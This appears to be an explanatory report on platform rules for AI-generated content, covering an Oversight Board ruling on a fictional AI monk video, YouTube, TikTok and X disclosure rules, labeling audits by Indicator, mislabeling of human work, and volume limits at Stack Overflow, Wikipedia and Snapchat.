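The Oversight Board's most recent ruling, *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026), published on December 8, considered whether a suspicious-looking AI video was fraudulent. In January 2026, a page that called itself an "AI narrator" posted the video, which showed a fictional Buddhist monk on a real peace march through the southern United States. The monk asked for "warmth, love and prayers", and the caption linked to a page selling subscriptions. A majority of the Board found no fraud because the account's profile and the linked page disclosed that the monk was fictional, but it still wanted an AI label on the post itself.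 A minority found the disclaimers unconvincing because users had to click through to see them. The majority also asked Meta to stop requiring an "urgent" appeal before it treats a post as charity fraud, a change that would apply equally to videos with human actors.

### Does the Board still think method is irrelevant?

The Oversight Board seems to have moved away from its 2024 position. In the Haifa decision it asked Meta to write separate rules for AI-generated content, and in September it asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report, according to Bell (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

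The first request is easier to reconcile with the Biden decision. The proposed rules would cover labels, disclosure and records of origin, and the Board explained that much AI content is not meant to deceive anyone. Meta could use one set of rules to tell users where a picture came from and another to decide whether to remove it. The request for priority would treat AI and human posts unequally, because reviewers have limited time. If they look at AI posts first, victims of human-made fakes will wait longer, and users will learn to claim in every complaint that the post is AI-generated.

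Speed is still a serious problem. The Haifa decision came almost nine months after the post. The Board also accepted a case about a fake video of Péter Magyar, posted in November 2025 when he led Hungary's opposition. By May 2026 he was prime minister, and the Board had to drop the case because the user had deleted the post (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*). EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checking organizations, had argued in that case that Meta should label anything with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, but a lower threshold would help only if Meta also found the posts sooner.

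### The rules on YouTube, TikTok and X

The other large platforms also mostly use the same rules for harmful AI and human posts, and add duties to disclose AI.

| | YouTube (October 2026) | TikTok (guidelines of September 2025) | X (manipulated-media rule of 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a harmful AI post break the same rule as a human one? | Yes | Yes, with extra bans on some realistic fakes | Yes; the rule covers deceptive media made by any method |
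| Must users disclose AI? | Yes, if the content looks realistic | Yes, if the content looks realistic | No general duty |
| Do mass-produced posts lose money or reach? | Repetitive channels cannot earn, with or without AI | Unoriginal posts can lose recommendations and earnings | Spam rules cover bulk posting by people and software |
| Can people have a fake likeness removed? | Yes, on request, though YouTube considers parody and public interest | Private adults can if they did not consent; public figures have less protection | Sexual fakes, yes; others only if they break another rule |

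YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* gives the most detailed account of what creators must disclose. They must disclose AI use in a realistic video of a tornado approaching a real city, or of a public figure confessing to a theft that never happened. They need not disclose a beauty filter, a fantasy scene of someone riding a unicorn, a script that AI wrote or a clone of their own voice. The last two exceptions resemble adoption, because the creator presents the words as their own. If creators repeatedly fail to disclose, YouTube can remove their videos or stop sharing advertising revenue with them.

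Since May 2026, YouTube has also applied labels itself when its software detects significant realistic AI use. In *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, YouTube promises that a label alone will not affect recommendations or earnings. This matters because YouTube still relies on creators to disclose their AI use, and honest creators would be at a disadvantage if disclosure reduced their audience.

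As written, X's rule looks the most like a parity standard, but Grok's editing of photographs to undress people shows that a platform's rule for users does little when its own chatbot makes the pictures.

### How often platforms label AI content

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested in October 2025 whether platforms kept their promises to label AI content. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labeled the highest share, 55 percent. TikTok labeled only content made with its own AI tool.

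In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos that it had made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| Platform | Share labeled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Much of the variation came from the hidden records that AI tools attach to files. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognized some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta apparently did not attach the industry's standard record to images from its own website, even though it helps run the group that promotes the standard.

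These tests were easy for the platforms because Indicator used well-known tools whose makers have promised to mark their output. Someone trying to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no mark, or strip the mark out. But Indicator ran both audits before the European and Californian labeling requirements took effect in August 2026, so the platforms may have improved since.

AI Forensics, a European research group, found a similar pattern in searches. Only about half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's search results had labels. On Instagram the figure was 23 percent, but that was only three of 13 posts. TikTok has labeled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. That total doesn't show whether the system works without a count of the videos it missed.

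### When platforms mistake human work for AI

Indicator posted only AI content, so its audits do not show how often platforms label human work by mistake. Meta made this mistake in 2024, when it put its first label, "Made with AI", on real photographs whose owners had used an editing program to remove a small blemish. Photographers complained, including former White House photographer Pete Souza. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July, and later moved the label into a menu when people had only edited the content with AI.

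The mistake can make an audience trust a creator less, as the experiment with labeled headlines suggests. Even a small error rate would affect many videos, because users upload more than 20 million to YouTube every day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). If most of them contain no realistic AI, and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of those, YouTube would mislabel more than 10,000 videos a day.

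YouTube lets creators correct most automatic AI labels themselves. This protects creators whose videos are wrongly labeled, but dishonest creators can also use it to change accurate labels. YouTube does not allow the correction if a human reviewer applied the label, if the creator used YouTube's own AI tools, or if the file carries certain records of its origin. YouTube's blog post limits the last exception to records showing that AI made the whole video. Its help page doesn't include that limit, so a creator who made only one small edit could be unable to correct the label.

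### Limits on volume

Some services restrict AI content because there is too much of it, regardless of what any single post contains. A person can generate an encyclopedia article with 30 references in a minute, but a volunteer may need an hour to discover that half the references do not exist. Before AI, writing an article took enough effort that volunteers could roughly keep up with checking the bad ones.

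Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned AI-written answers in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. It did so because the answers were often wrong, usually looked right and took almost no effort to post. In 2023 the company told its volunteer moderators to stop suspending people on suspicion of using AI, because it believed that many of them had not used it. Moderators went on strike, arguing that wrong answers would overwhelm the site.

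Wikipedia chose a rule that requires less guesswork. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete an AI-written article without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that no person reviewed it, such as a leftover sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or citations of books that do not exist. The rule resembles Europe's exemption for text that an editor has checked, but administrators look for evidence in the article instead of trusting a claim of review. An author can escape the rule by removing the leftover sentence and checking the references, but doing so spares volunteers some of that work.

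Snapchat went further in August 2026, when it stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, according to Compare the Cloud. Users can still post them. The policy spares viewers from junk, but it also takes the audience away from careful work, such as an animated history lesson, and gives its makers a reason to hide their use of AI.

YouTube's limit on repetitive videos treats AI and human work more equally. In 2025, YouTube denied advertising revenue to channels that looked mass-produced, including ones that only read out other people's websites, changed the pitch of songs, or made AI videos from generic templates. YouTube reworded the policy in July 2026, and the changes do not ban AI videos, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026).

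One part of the new wording does single out AI. Tubefilter reports that channels cannot earn money from an AI character that "presents itself as a human expert" on health, law, finance or politics. A human with no medical training can still earn money by recommending the same herbal remedy. This difference is easiest to defend as a rule against impersonation, as is California's bot law.

Rules about accounts also suit the way people produce AI content. AI Forensics found that automated accounts specializing in AI had posted more than 80 percent of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results. TikTok is testing software to find and remove AI spam accounts that cover politics, finance and medicine, according to Stacked Marketer's *Platforms are drawing new lines around AI content and scam ads*. Removing one such account can take down thousands of posts, and a platform can often identify the account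 by its posting rate or false identity without proving how it made each video.

The Haifa video finally came down because Meta disabled three accounts behind the page that posted it, for misrepresenting who ran the page, inflating its engagement and having links to a banned account. The same rules would have applied if the video had been footage of an old earthquake. The page had been eligible to earn money from its viewers, and Meta investigated the page only after the Board asked who was behind it.
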